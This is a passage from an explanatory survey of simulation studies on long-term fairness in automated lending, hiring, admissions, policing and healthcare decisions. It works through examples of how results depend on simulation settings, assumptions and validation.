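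The harm from wrongly labelling someone low-prospect depends on what help they then get. They lose five steps of job hunting either way. They may get useful training in exchange, but if the service helps only people labelled high-prospect, they get nothing.

The narrower gap is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because Scher and colleagues measured it among people still looking for work, including those in training. They attribute the skill-only model's one success to skilled members of the advantaged group finding jobs quickly, which lowered the average skill of those who remained. The group-aware model's success may be partly due to a similar effect, since it keeps able members of the disadvantaged group in training and therefore in the average. That model narrowed the gap even when people labelled low-prospect got no help.

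To add an employment service to the simulation, Scher and colleagues had to choose how fast help works, how long it takes and what happens when someone gets the wrong kind. They also assumed that there are enough jobs for everyone with sufficient skill, so helping one person never leaves another without a job. They call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that a shortage of jobs would probably change the results.

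### When only some employers adopt a fairness rule

In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (2021), Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton simulated employers that compete for applicants. They asked whether a fairness rule adopted by k% of employers brings k% of the benefit it would bring if all employers adopted it.

The simulated job market has 50 employers, and 1,250 new applicants enter it in every round. Each applicant applies to one employer, and each employer hires 10 people. Applicants who find no job after 10 rounds leave. Group B, the disadvantaged group, scores lower on average than group A. Non-compliant employers hire the 10 highest scorers. Compliant employers follow one of two versions of demographic parity. Under global parity, group B's share of an employer's hires matches its share of the population. Under local parity, it matches group B's share of that employer's applicants.

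When no employer complies, members of group B are about 75% as likely as members of group A to get a job. Dai and colleagues measure benefit on a scale from 0% at that ratio to 100% when both groups have equal chances. If applicants choose employers at random, the benefit rises in proportion to the number of compliant employers.

Group B's share of jobs rises more slowly under global parity if members of group B prefer compliant employers and members of group A prefer the others. Suppose group B makes up 25% of applicants and gets 20% of the jobs when no employer complies, which corresponds to the ratio of 75%. Half the employers then adopt global parity and hire 25% of their staff from group B. If the other half still hired 20% from group B, its overall share would be 22.5%, which is about half the benefit of full compliance. But the non-compliant employers now get fewer applications from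 group B. If they hire only 17% of their staff from it, its overall share is 21%, which is about a fifth of the benefit.

Dai and colleagues also simulated applicants who adapt. After every round, each group shifted its applications slightly towards whichever type of employer had accepted more of its members.

| Rule of compliant employers | Group B's share of the population | Benefit when applicants adapt |
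|---|---|---|
| Global parity | 25% | About half when 80% of employers comply |
| Global parity | 50% | None when 80% comply |
| Local parity | 25% | None until 20% comply, all of it at around 30% |
| Local parity | 50% | None until about 40% comply, all of it at about 50% |

Most of this happens because applicants keep shifting until their group has the same chance of a job at both types of employer. Non-compliant employers use one cutoff score for everybody. If some members of each group still apply to each type, compliant employers must in effect have the same cutoff, since each group's chances are the same at both. The whole market then hires as it would if nobody complied.

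Under local parity, this changes once compliant employers have enough jobs for all the members of group B who would have found work anyway. If group B is 25% of applicants and would get 20% of the jobs, the benefit starts when 20% of employers comply. It is complete at 25%, when compliant employers can give group B its full share of jobs. If group B is half of the applicants and the starting ratio is again 75%, the benefit starts at 43% and is complete at 50%. All four figures are close to the simulated results. The argument is less accurate for global parity with group B at 25% of applicants. By this argument, there should be no benefit until 80% of employers comply, but in the simulation about half of the benefit had already appeared by then.

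Equal chances across the market can also hide segregation. Under local parity, when applicants adapted, non-compliant employers ended up receiving no applications from group B. Under global parity, an auditor who compared acceptance rates might conclude that compliant and non-compliant employers behaved alike, because applicants had moved until the rates were similar. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to examine the hiring rules or who applies where.

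The shortfall depends entirely on how applicants choose employers. To adapt as they do in the simulation, applicants must know which employers comply and how each type of employer treated their group in the previous round. Dai and colleagues don't claim that real job seekers behave this way, but they argue that a regulator shouldn't take proportional progress for granted if even such a simple market departs from it.

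### More lenders for the same borrowers

Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) simulated lending in *Systemic Fairness* and found a more encouraging effect of having several institutions. Their simulation has 1,000 people, each with a probability of repaying that starts out lower on average in the protected group. In each of 50 rounds, 100 people apply to every lender. Repaying raises a borrower's probability by 0.05, and defaulting lowers it by 0.05. Averaged over 100 runs for each setting, the gap in true positive rates between groups was smaller across a market with two lenders than when either lender operated alone.

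The arithmetic is simple if a good borrower needs only one approval and the lenders make independent errors. Suppose each lender accepts 80% of the good borrowers in one group and 50% in the other, a gap of 30 points. With two such lenders, 96% and 75% get at least one approval, so the gap shrinks to 21 points. In general, for two identical lenders with acceptance rates p₁ and p₂,

gap with two lenders = gap with one × (2 − p₁ − p₂)

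A second lender therefore widens the gap if the two groups' acceptance rates add up to less than 100%. For example, if each lender accepts 30% of good borrowers in one group and 10% in the other, the gap grows from 20 to 32 percentage points. If the second lender uses the same score and cutoff as the first, the gap stays the same because both lenders reject the same people.

Ray and colleagues next simulated 20 lenders and 100,000 people. When everyone applied to all 20, almost every good borrower got a loan and the gap was small. The gap grew when members of the protected group applied to only three lenders chosen at random, and shrank again when they chose the three from the half of lenders with the lowest thresholds. Ray and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage competition and remove the drawbacks of applying, such as the drop in credit score that follows a credit check.

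That advice depends on how much borrowers gain from repaying and lose from defaulting. Ray and colleagues made the two equal, so their borrowers break even at a 50% chance of repaying. If the loss were twice the gain, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, the break-even chance would be two thirds, and a new lender with a low threshold would do harm by accepting people below that level. The simulated lenders keep their thresholds fixed, whereas a real bank might become stricter if most of its applicants had already failed elsewhere.

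When both lenders required an 80% chance of repayment, making their predictions more accurate for both groups unexpectedly lowered true positive rates and widened the gap between the groups. Many good borrowers in the simulation had a true repayment chance somewhat below 80%, and a less accurate lender accepted some of them by mistake.

### Colleges that choose from the same pool

In the simulation by Ray and colleagues, one lender's approval doesn't use up a borrower whom another lender wants. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, studied ranked colleges, where it does. Every applicant prefers the colleges in the same order, so the top college picks first and the others choose from those who remain. Each college wants high scores, but also pays a penalty that grows as the minority's share of its entrants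 departs from a common target. The share of minority applicants then changes:

next year's share of applicants = this year's share + η × (share of admitted students − this year's share of applicants)

where η is the strength of the response. If the minority makes up 25% of applicants and 31% of admitted students, and η is 0.5, its share of applicants rises to 28% the next year.

Puranik and colleagues prove that the minority's share of applicants and of admissions converges to the target if both groups have the same score distribution, there are very many applicants, and colleges give the target any positive weight. The proof also requires η to shrink over time in a particular way, but in their simulation the share rose from 25% to the target of 40% even with η fixed at 0.5. If colleges consider only scores, the minority's share of applicants stays where it started.

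The proof doesn't cover groups with different score distributions, so Puranik and colleagues simulated those cases. When the minority's average score was 4.9 instead of 5, with a slightly wider spread, the share still settled, but how close it came to the target depended on how much weight colleges gave the target. The same was true with score distributions based on American law school records, in which the groups differ much more. A small preference is therefore enough to reach the target in the case the proof covers, but not in general.

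Puranik and colleagues then let only the highest scorers at each college, rather than all admitted students, serve as role models for future applicants. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 applicants are from the minority, and the two groups have identical score distributions. Two colleges each admit 100 people, including 40 from the minority, and the top half of each college's entrants become role models.

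| | Top college | Second college | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| From the minority | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Role models | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Role models from the minority | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The top college takes the best 16% of minority applicants and the best 8% of majority applicants. Everyone in the top 5% of either group gets in and becomes a role model there, so the minority supplies 25% of that college's role models, the same as its share of applicants. The second college chooses from the remaining applicants. All 60 of its majority entrants have higher scores than any of its 40 minority entrants, so none of its role models come from the minority.

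Overall, the minority makes up 40% of admitted students but only 12.5% of role models. With η at 0.5, its share of applicants falls from 25% to about 19% the next year. If both colleges had ignored the target, which was meant to help the minority, and admitted on scores alone, the minority would have supplied 25% of the role models at each, and its share of applicants would have stayed at 25%.

In the simulation with three colleges, where entrants above their college's median score were the role models, the minority's share of applicants fell steadily. Puranik and colleagues also prove that if the bar for being a role model is high enough, the minority can disappear from the applicant pool. This risk comes from having several colleges, since with only one, a very high bar leaves the minority's share unchanged.

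Coordination may prevent the decline. When a central planner chose all the admissions together to maximise the colleges' combined objectives, the simulated share of minority applicants ended up close to the target. But Puranik and colleagues call the planner's early decisions undesirable in the real world and not well understood, and colleges that coordinated admissions might be accused of collusion. Another solution is for colleges to help more students succeed after admission, so that role models include people who did not arrive with the highest scores.

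Studies support the idea that role models encourage people to enter a field, but Puranik and colleagues had no data on how admissions change who applies. The same admissions policy leads to the target under one plausible assumption and to a shrinking minority under another. Before using these results, a college would have to find out which of its students influence future applicants.

### Simulating whole systems

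Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025), in *MAFE*, offer a toolkit for simulations with several institutions, or several departments of one institution. (The name stands for Multi-Agent Fair Environments.) It has three environments:

- **Loans:** one part of a bank approves applications, another decides who gets their money first and a third can reduce borrowers' repayments.
- **Healthcare:** an insurer sets premiums, a hospital allocates beds and a central planner divides a budget between hospitals, public health and insurance subsidies.
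- **Education:** one part of a university admits students and another spends its budget, while an employer sets salaries and a central planner funds schools, the university and incentives for diversity.

Simulating several decision-makers lets researchers look for problems that no single decision-maker could fix. Insurance, for example, does little for patients in a region without enough hospital beds. In the loan environment, Lazri and colleagues found that training all three parts of the bank together achieved a better combination of profit, access and fairness than training any one part alone. The bank learned to approve nearly everyone and reduced repayments to keep default rates similar across groups.

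In these experiments, however, all the decision-makers in an environment pursue the same objective. The simulated insurer learned to charge premiums close to the $1,000 maximum while the planner used public money to make them affordable. A real insurer and a real government would have conflicting interests in that arrangement. The toolkit lets users give each institution its own goals, but users have to decide what those goals are.

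Users also have to decide how people respond. The starting populations come from real loan records and surveys, though Lazri and colleagues resampled them to enlarge the gaps between groups. The rules for what happens next are mostly invented. In the healthcare environment, a healthy person's chance of falling ill in a given time step is

A × (1 if uninsured, 0 if insured) + B × (health risk score)/5

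where the score runs from 1 to 5, and the user chooses A and B. If A is 0.1 and B is 0.2, someone with a score of 3 has a 12% chance of falling ill with insurance and a 22% chance without it. Insurance nearly halves the risk in this case because of the value chosen for A. When Lazri and colleagues report that universal insurance reduced deaths in their simulation, they confirm that the environment works as they designed it, but they don't provide evidence about how many lives insurance saves.

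The formulas for recovery and death need 12 more constants, and the effect of public health spending needs another five. This brings the total to 19, not counting the cost of a hospital bed or the time it takes to build one. Checking how much the results depend on these choices is hard, since trying just three values for each constant would mean running more than a billion combinations.

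## How results depend on the settings of the simulation

Nobody can run a billion combinations of settings, so every simulation study samples only a few, and some studies report only one. How much a reader can conclude from the sample depends on the kind of claim.

A single comparison is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. In Google's lending simulation, equality of opportunity left the worse-off group further behind than plain profit-seeking did, so it is false that this never happens in the world that simulation describes. The same comparison can't show that the outcome is usual, since most other settings might produce the opposite, and it can't show why the outcome occurred. To find the cause, researchers have to change one setting, keep the rest the same and run the program again.

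If someone has shown that a fairness rule can cause a particular harm, a bank about to adopt the rule has good reason to look for that harm. A regulator who wants to impose the rule on every bank also needs to know how often the harm occurs and under what conditions.

### Six ways to get a different answer

Chance alone can produce a gap between groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes a deliberately simple model in which two groups with equal advantages drift apart at random for a while before the gap closes again. A researcher who ran such a model once and stopped early would see inequality and might look for a cause that doesn't exist. Repeating the run with other random seeds guards against this mistake.

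The starting population also matters, though its effect can be hard to separate from chance. Palit and colleagues halved and doubled the initial wealth gap in Eutopia, with a bank that faced an automatically weighted penalty on the gap. The average final gap rose from 252 thousand dollars to 497 thousand when they halved the initial gap, and to 673 thousand when they doubled it. It would be odd if both changes widened the final gap, and the rise after halving could easily be due to chance. The average of 497 thousand comes from 10 runs with a standard deviation of 563 thousand, so its standard error is about 178 thousand.

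Numerical settings can have a clearer effect. When Palit and colleagues halved the strength of the population's response to loans, the average final gap fell to $96,000, and no run ended with a gap above $120,000. When they doubled the strength, some runs became unstable.

Which rule looks better can depend on how long the simulation runs. When the bank in Eutopia was penalised for the gap in true positive rates, the wealth gap stayed below $150,000 for the first 900 episodes and reached $1,087,000 by episode 3,000. When the bank maximised the lower of the two true positive rates, the wealth gap stayed below $150,000 for the first 2,700 episodes and then grew. Stopping early would hide inequality in Eutopia, whereas it would exaggerate inequality in the meritocracy model. WhyNot, the simulator of the delayed-impact model, runs for a single round by default.

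A policy that nobody would want can score well on some fairness measures. Palit and colleagues also simulated seven banks that followed fixed rules instead of learning. The bank that left the smallest wealth gap rejected everybody, so the gap stayed at its initial 13 thousand dollars. The choice of measure also affects whether fairness seems to conflict with profit. In the lending study in *FairSense*, one combination of settings did well on both profit and the gap in approval rates, but profit conflicted with narrowing the gap in credit scores.

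Finally, results can depend on the equations themselves. If one group in the meritocracy model has a very small "affinity advantage", a network effect in its favour, the separation no longer closes and can last indefinitely. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) analyses a similar dependence mathematically. Being accepted may help people become better qualified later, or it may weaken their motivation to stay qualified. According to VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, imposing fairness helps only if the first effect is stronger. A simulation that includes only that effect will never reveal the other possibility, however many seeds and settings its users try.

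### How much repetition helps

Suppose researchers draw 300 settings at random and find that a fairness rule never widens the gap. If the rule widened it in a share p of all the settings they might have drawn, the chance of seeing no such case would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 1%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%. The general rule is 3 divided by the number of settings, so 30 clean results give a limit of roughly 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

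A result such as "the rule did harm in 6% of cases" depends partly on the range and distribution from which the researchers drew the cases. Suppose a rule does harm whenever a default costs the bank less than 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. If researchers draw the ratio of this cost to these earnings evenly between 1 and 10, they will find harm in about 5.6% of settings. If they draw it from the same range so that each doubling is equally likely, they will find harm in about 17.6%. If they draw it only from 4 to 10, they will find no harm, however many settings they try.

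Repeating a simulation with new random seeds tests only whether its result holds at one setting. Ray and colleagues ran each setting of their two-lender simulation 100 times and reported the mean, which removes most of the noise but doesn't show how often a second lender widened the gap. They also tried four approval thresholds and two levels of prediction accuracy, then extended both to their full range in an appendix. But their table of settings lists only one reward for repaying and one penalty for defaulting, so their results cover lenders that differ in caution and accuracy but not borrowers who lose more from a default than they gain from a repayment.

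### FairSense: ranking the settings

*FairSense*, by Yining She and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt so far to vary many settings in one study. Its user lists the choices that a designer controls, such as the bank's rule, and the uncertain features of the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. Each combination is a configuration. The program runs every configuration repeatedly and keeps a trace of each run, which records the applicants, the decisions and the state of the population at every step. It stops repeating a configuration when

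1.96 × standard deviation / (mean × √number of runs) < 0.05

so that the 95% margin of error is less than 5% of the average unfairness.

The number of runs needed varies widely. The lending study needed 6,844 traces for 768 configurations, or about nine each, so repeated runs must have given similar results. In Eutopia, the bank that maximised the lower true positive rate left an average gap of 208, with a standard deviation of 1,329. Meeting the *FairSense* standard for that result would take about 63,000 runs instead of 10, and each run takes about an hour.

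*FairSense* then scores each trace for the sensitivity analysis by subtracting the gap at the first step from the largest gap at any step. A linear regression estimates how much each setting, and each pair of settings, changes this score and what share of the variation it accounts for. A positive coefficient in the table means more unfairness. The coefficient is the effect of switching between two options or, for a numerical setting, of an increase of one standard deviation.

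| Study | Setting | Coefficient | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Profit-maximising bank instead of equal-opportunity bank | −0.0251 | 77% |
| Lending | A default costs the bank less | +0.0085 | 9% |
| Opioid risk scores | XGBoost instead of a neural network | +0.0112 | 97% |
| Policing | Share of incidents found outside hot spots | −0.0346 | 69% |
| Policing | Share of incidents found in hot spots | +0.0090 | 5% |

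In the lending study, switching from the equal-opportunity bank to the profit-maximising bank reduced the growth of the gap in approval rates between Black and white borrowers by about 2.5 percentage points. The cost of a default to the bank mattered only for the equal-opportunity bank, which let the gap grow more when defaults cost less. For the profit-maximising bank, a further term in the regression (−0.0084) cancelled this effect almost exactly. The drop in a borrower's score after a default had a similar but smaller effect. Of the 15 terms in the regression, 10 hardly mattered.

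The opioid study examines software that American doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of addiction. A patient with an inflated score may get too little medication and visit more doctors, which raises the score further. The study simulated this loop with hospital records and measured the gap in average risk scores between men and women. On average, the gap grew from 0.25% to 2.86%. Nearly all of the variation in results came from the choice between two prediction methods, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. The doctors' threshold for prescribing and the rules for how patients respond made little difference.

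For policing, the researchers measured how unevenly an algorithm spread its predicted hot spots across districts. The average unevenness score rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over a run. When police found 10 percentage points more of the incidents outside hot spots, the score rose by about 3.5 points less. This agrees with the urn model, in which the problem arises because police learn little about places they rarely visit.

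Trying every configuration quickly becomes impractical, so *FairSense* can also choose a small set in which every pair of values from two different settings occurs at least once. For lending, 33 configurations took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours and gave a similar ranking. With ten settings of two values each, 12 configurations cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 1,024. The smaller set may miss a harm that occurs only when three or more settings have particular values together.

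### What the ranking leaves out

The lending score measures how much a bank's unfairness grows from its starting level. Suppose one bank's approval rates for two groups differ by 30 percentage points at the start and 32 at worst, while another bank's differ by 10 at the start and 15 at worst. The first bank gets the better score, 2 against 5, although its gap is always much larger. The finding that the profit-maximising bank is fairest means only that its gap in approval rates grew less. It is therefore weak support for the Google result, which concerned credit scores.

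The ranking also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. In the policing study, police found between 20% and 50% of incidents outside hot spots, depending on the configuration. If the range had been 20% to 35%, this setting's share of the variation would have fallen from 69% to about 41%, assuming its effect is linear. All 105 policing configurations used the same forecasting algorithm and 50 hot spots, so the regression cannot rank either choice. Police found at least 80% of incidents inside hot spots in every configuration, so the study includes no case in which they were equally good at finding crime inside and outside hot spots.

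The ranges of settings used for lending favour the profit-maximising bank. A default cost the bank 3 to 10 times what it earned on a repaid loan. Defaulting lowered the borrower's score by 16 to 40 points, while repaying raised it by 8 to 20. In only 4 of the 128 combinations of these three settings would the bank profit from a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score. The ranges exclude the bank in Google's lending demonstration, which loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

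She and colleagues argue that the user doesn't need an accurate model of the world, because uncertain features can become settings and the analysis will show which ones deserve attention. That works for a number, such as the points lost after a default, but not for a process that nobody wrote into the program, such as applicants giving up. They also point out that their results agree with those of Liu and colleagues on lending and Ensign and colleagues on policing. But their equations come largely from that work and related papers, so the agreement mostly confirms that the program behaves as one would expect from its sources.

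### Two lending simulations that disagree

In Google's simulation, the profit-maximising bank left a smaller credit gap than the equal-opportunity bank. In Eutopia, the two were about equally harmful, with wealth gaps of $1.181 million and $1.087 million. Palit and colleagues say they reproduced the Google result for the equal-opportunity bank and found the profit-maximising bank just as bad in the long run. But the two studies differ in at least eight ways.

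| | Google's simulation | Eutopia |
|---|---|---|
| Groups' chances of repaying at the start | Lower on average in one group | The same spread in both |
| Effect of a default on the borrower | Lowers the credit score | None |
| Later chance of repaying | Changes with the score | Fixed for each person |
| Who applies | Drawn from the population whatever the bank has done | Richer groups apply more, and approvals bring more applications |
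| How the bank decides | Score thresholds | A neural network that learns by trial and error |
| How equality of opportunity works | A constraint at every step | A penalty with a weight that changes |
| Who counts as a good borrower | People who would repay | People whose records suggest an income above $50,000 |
| Measure of the gap | Average chance of repaying | Average wealth |

Several of these differences could explain the disagreement on their own. Overlending hurts borrowers in Google's simulation but can't hurt them in Eutopia, so the equal-opportunity bank's main fault in the first simulation is missing from the second. The code for *Fairness is not Static* also gives the bank direct access to data on the distribution of scores, while the bank in Eutopia has to learn whom to accept.

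The penalty may also explain why the equal-opportunity bank and the profit-maximising bank ended close together in Eutopia. The equal-opportunity bank met its target whenever the true positive rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. The weight on fairness was at its minimum for more than 93% of the run, so a large difference between the banks would have been surprising.

But they might have ended close together even under a strict constraint. Men and women in Eutopia have the same distribution of default risks, so a profit-maximising bank that knew everyone's risk would accept the safest 51% of each group. In Google's simulation the groups' risks differ, so a bank has to depart from its most profitable thresholds to equalise true positive rates.

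The published results can't show which explanation is right, because everything in the table changed at once. Changing one feature at a time might not show it either. If defaults became costly for Eutopia's borrowers but the two groups still had equal risks, the two banks might still lend in almost the same way. The change would then seem unimportant, even if it mattered a great deal in a population with unequal risks.

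A proper test would run the missing combinations of settings. There are seven differences besides the measure of the gap, which makes 128 combinations, and testing two banks with 10 seeds each would take 2,560 runs. Palit and colleagues ran their learning banks 290 times, so the project would be large but not unreasonable. The 12 configurations that cover every pair of ten settings would also cover every pair of these seven, in only 240 runs. Eutopia can already hold application rates constant or let a person's default risk change, so part of the work is done.

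Disagreements of this kind are hard to resolve across the whole field. Creager and co-authors (2019) observe that papers on fairness over time tend to follow the same outline. Each models one domain, shows that some ordinary policy becomes unfair in it, and offers a fairer one. Yet the models have little in common formally. Creager and co-authors propose writing them all as causal diagrams, which show what directly affects what. That would at least make it easier to compile a table like the one above.

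### What a study should report

ML-fairness-gym recommends publishing a study's settings and seeds, along with a main file that regenerates its plots. Liu's *delayedimpact* provides code for reproducing the delayed-impact experiments, and She et al. released their code with the results of all three case studies. Rerunning a study with its original seed can only confirm the published number, so the code is more useful for letting a sceptic change a setting that the study kept fixed.

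Readers also need to know which ranges the researchers tried, why they chose them and which settings they never varied. For example, Palit and colleagues use a fixed weight of 1.87 in Eutopia. They explain that they took it from the point where the automatic weights for two of their objectives crossed during training, but their tables contain no other fixed weight, so a reader can't tell whether 1.5 or 2.5 would have done as well.

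Studies with only a few runs should report the result of each one. Ten final gaps from Eutopia, each with a plus or minus sign, would fit on one line and show how often each group finished ahead.

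## How closely the simulated population matches a real one

Publishing every setting and seed lets other people repeat a simulation, but repeating it doesn't show whether real applicants behave like the simulated ones. That requires validation, which means checking whether the model's equations describe real people. Modellers distinguish this from verification, which means checking whether the code computes what those equations specify.

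According to its developers, ML-fairness-gym replicates the dynamics of five earlier papers, including the delayed-impact model of lending. This verifies that the code implements the papers' equations, but not that the equations describe real borrowers. In the delayed-impact model, a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points, so someone with a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average from a loan. If a real default lowered the score by 300 points, the same person would lose 37.5 points on average, and the code would still reproduce the published results.

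### Real records, invented responses

Simulations that use "real-world data" are usually semi-synthetic, with only the starting population taken from records. The *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods for long-term fairness as "solely based on simulations" with known parameters. Two later studies show where the recorded data ends and the simulation begins. Valdrighi and colleagues studied selective labels, and Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, trained decision-makers on a population that responds to their decisions.

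| Simulation | What comes from real records | What the researchers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Lending (Valdrighi and colleagues) | Credit scores and the odds of repaying at each score | The score rises one step after repayment, falls one step after default and stays put after rejection |
| Bail (Valdrighi and colleagues) | Defendants' ages, prior offences and reoffending | A released defendant who reoffends gains one prior offence; nothing else changes |
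| Exam preparation (Valdrighi and colleagues) | Candidates for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, and their odds of passing | A place on the preparatory course or a pass raises the odds next time; age lowers them |
| Income (Yin and colleagues) | Sex, income and other details from US records | People copy whichever members of their own group are doing better |

The bail simulation is the least detailed. Jail doesn't change the simulated defendants, although it might make real people more or less likely to reoffend. The payoffs are also invented. Releasing someone who doesn't reoffend earns 0.1 units, and releasing someone who does loses 0.9. One algorithm finished every run with exactly the 1,000 units it started with, which is the score for granting bail to nobody. Valdrighi and colleagues say that this environment doesn't fully represent criminal justice.

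The way a simulation uses real records can also introduce assumptions. In the income simulation, "qualified" means earning more than $50,000 a year. When the share of qualified people rises, the program gives more weight to the records of high earners. This assumes that newly qualified people will have records similar to those of people who already qualified. But a woman who got her first well-paid job because employers changed their hiring rules might have a quite different record.

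Real starting data are useful because they make the first round of decisions realistic. But long-term fairness depends on all the later rounds, in which the simulated population changes according to rules its programmers chose.

### Three rules that fit the same file

Ordinary lending data aren't enough to estimate a simulation's rules for how applicants' chances of repaying change over time. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and accepts 80 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 50 of 100 in group 2. The accepted applicants all start with an 80% chance, and their average stays at 80%. The rejected applicants each had a 60% chance on the day they applied. The bank has no data on them after that day, so its records can't be used to estimate how their chances changed.

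The file therefore fits any assumption about what happens to them. They might pay down old debts and gain 2 percentage points a year until they reach 80%. They might turn to expensive lenders and lose 2 points a year. Or they might stay at 60%, as in the delayed-impact model.

| | Group 1's average chance of repaying | Group 2's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of application | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
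| Ten years later, if rejected people gain 2 points a year | 80% | 80% | none |
| Ten years later, if they stay the same | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Ten years later, if they lose 2 points a year | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

The gap closes or doubles, and a larger file of the same kind would be no help in choosing between the two forecasts.

The choice also affects what counts as overlending. In the earlier example of repeated lending, repaying a loan adds 5 points to a borrower's chance of repaying the next one, and defaulting takes away 10. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying therefore lowers that chance by 1 point on average. The bank should refuse if rejection leaves the chance unchanged, but if rejection lowers it by 2 points, the loan does less harm. The Google finding that an equal-opportunity bank can hurt the group it favours depends on the assumption that rejection leaves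 people unchanged, which a lender's own records can't confirm.

Better records could settle this question. Credit bureaus keep scoring people after a bank turns them down, so a researcher who followed every applicant's score for several years could rule out at least two of the three assumptions.

### Estimating whether rejected people would have repaid

The method of Valdrighi and colleagues fills in the missing repayment outcomes with predictions and then limits the damage that wrong predictions can do.

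The method sets a tolerance for the true gap between groups, 5 percentage points in the experiments, and splits it in half. The gap the bank measures using its predictions must stay below 2.5 points, and so must the distortion that prediction errors could add. (The limits are stricter for equality of opportunity.) If both conditions hold, the true gap can't exceed 5 points.

The bank can't observe its prediction errors on rejected people, so it estimates them from similar people it once accepted. Suppose 100 applicants had middling scores and earlier versions of the policy accepted 10 of them. Each of those 10 then stands in for nine rejected applicants. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few accepted people stand in for many rejected ones, so the algorithm also penalises policies that make the two groups too different. In practice this pushes the bank to accept some risky applicants.

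In the lending simulation, the method left an average gap in true positive rates of 3 points. A comparison algorithm with access to every hidden outcome left 5 points, and four others, which measured fairness only among accepted applicants or not at all, left between 30 and 41. However, the method earned about 40% as much as the bank with no fairness aim, excluding the 1,000 units that every bank started with. In the exam simulation, where the aim was equal pass rates, no algorithm reduced the gap below 12 points, even with access to the hidden outcomes, because the starting differences and the assumed rules of change affected the gap more than who got a place.

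The method requires that every kind of person the bank might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy, a condition Valdrighi and colleagues call overlap. If the bank has never accepted anyone with a score below 500, it has no past borrowers who can represent those applicants. In a test where the bank always refused applicants below a cutoff, the method still kept the lending gap at 5 points, so it may tolerate small violations of overlap. The method also assumes that the odds of repaying at each score, and the way scores change, stay fixed over time. A recession would break both assumptions. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically, but this helps only after the bank has collected enough data under the new conditions.

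Each algorithm trained for 500,000 simulated steps before testing. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by deploying a policy may be infeasible where decisions have serious consequences, and they leave a version that learns from historical records to future work.

### Role models or stigma

Even a complete history of every applicant may not be enough to simulate the population accurately if the decision-maker has always used the same rule. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, modelled a college whose decisions affect how well later applicants do. The two groups of applicants have the same distribution of ability, but bias in society reduces the disadvantaged group's chances of success. For example, a bias factor of 0.8 lowers a disadvantaged applicant's chance of succeeding from 50% to 40%.

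Admissions might change the bias in two ways. Under a role-model effect, the bias shrinks as the college admits more people from the disadvantaged group. Under a stigma effect, the bias depends on how well admitted students from that group do compared with the rest, so admitting weaker students can make it worse.

An invented example shows why past records might not distinguish them. Every year a college admits 20% of applicants from each of two groups, and 70% of the students it admits from group B graduate. Among all applicants, 60% in group A and 50% in group B are well prepared. These figures never change. Now consider two rules for group B:

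- **Role models:** the well-prepared share changes by half a point for every point by which the group's admission rate differs from 20%.
- **Stigma:** the well-prepared share changes by half a point for every point by which the group's graduation rate differs from 70%.

Both rules fit the records exactly, whether the records cover two years or fifty, because neither rate has ever changed. The college then admits 30% of group B. Only 40% of the extra students graduate, which lowers the group's graduation rate to 60%. If the role-model rule is right, 55% of group B's applicants are well prepared the next year, and the gap between the groups falls from 10 points to 5. If the stigma rule is right, the share drops to 45% and the gap grows to 15 points.

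Segal and colleagues found the same conflict when they calculated the best policy for a college that wants as many successful students as possible. When the bias was mild enough for the college to invest in reducing it, the best policy set a lower admission threshold for the disadvantaged group under the role-model effect and a higher one under the stigma effect. When both effects operated, the best threshold depended on the mixture, and for some mixtures the effects cancelled out. When the bias was severe, the fairly short-sighted college in their main example admitted nobody from the disadvantaged group, whichever effects operated.

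In Segal and colleagues' simulation, a college that gave more weight to the future had a fairer result but fewer successful students in the next round. Over 150 rounds, it did better on both measures, but this college knew which rule applied.

The college then had to learn the rule by updating its beliefs after each round. It could act on a single plausible rule, on the average over several, or on the worst case among several. Averaging usually worked best, but the ranking depended on the true rule, and a strategy that produced many successful students sometimes did badly on fairness.

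This test is more realistic than giving the college the right equations, but it is still easier than the task a real college would face. The college knew every applicant's chance of success, and the formula it was fitting included terms that could represent either effect. Real admissions officers might be dealing with an effect that the formula leaves out. The experiment also ran for 500 rounds of admissions, which would take 500 years at a college that admits students once a year.

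### What a policy learns inside a simulator

A program can get through 500 rounds quickly if the applicants are simulated. In exchange, the policy it learns suits the simulated applicants.

Yin and colleagues' experiments are a clear case. They model how people respond with replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary game theory, in which a type of behaviour spreads when it pays better than average:

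next share qualified = current share × (average payoff to qualified people / average payoff to everyone)

The researchers choose the payoffs. In their main set-up, everyone prefers acceptance to rejection, but accepted people do better if they are unqualified, because they have avoided the effort of becoming qualified.

Suppose an accepted person gets a payoff of 2 if qualified and 3 if not, a rejected person gets 1 if qualified and 0 if not, and half the population is qualified. If the bank accepts everyone, the average payoff is 2.5 and the qualified share falls to 0.5 × 2/2.5, or 40%. If it accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of the others, the average payoff is 1.8 for qualified people and 1.2 overall, so the share rises to 75%. If the two payoffs for accepted people are swapped, so that a loan is worth more to someone who is qualified, accepting everyone instead raises the share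 to 60%.

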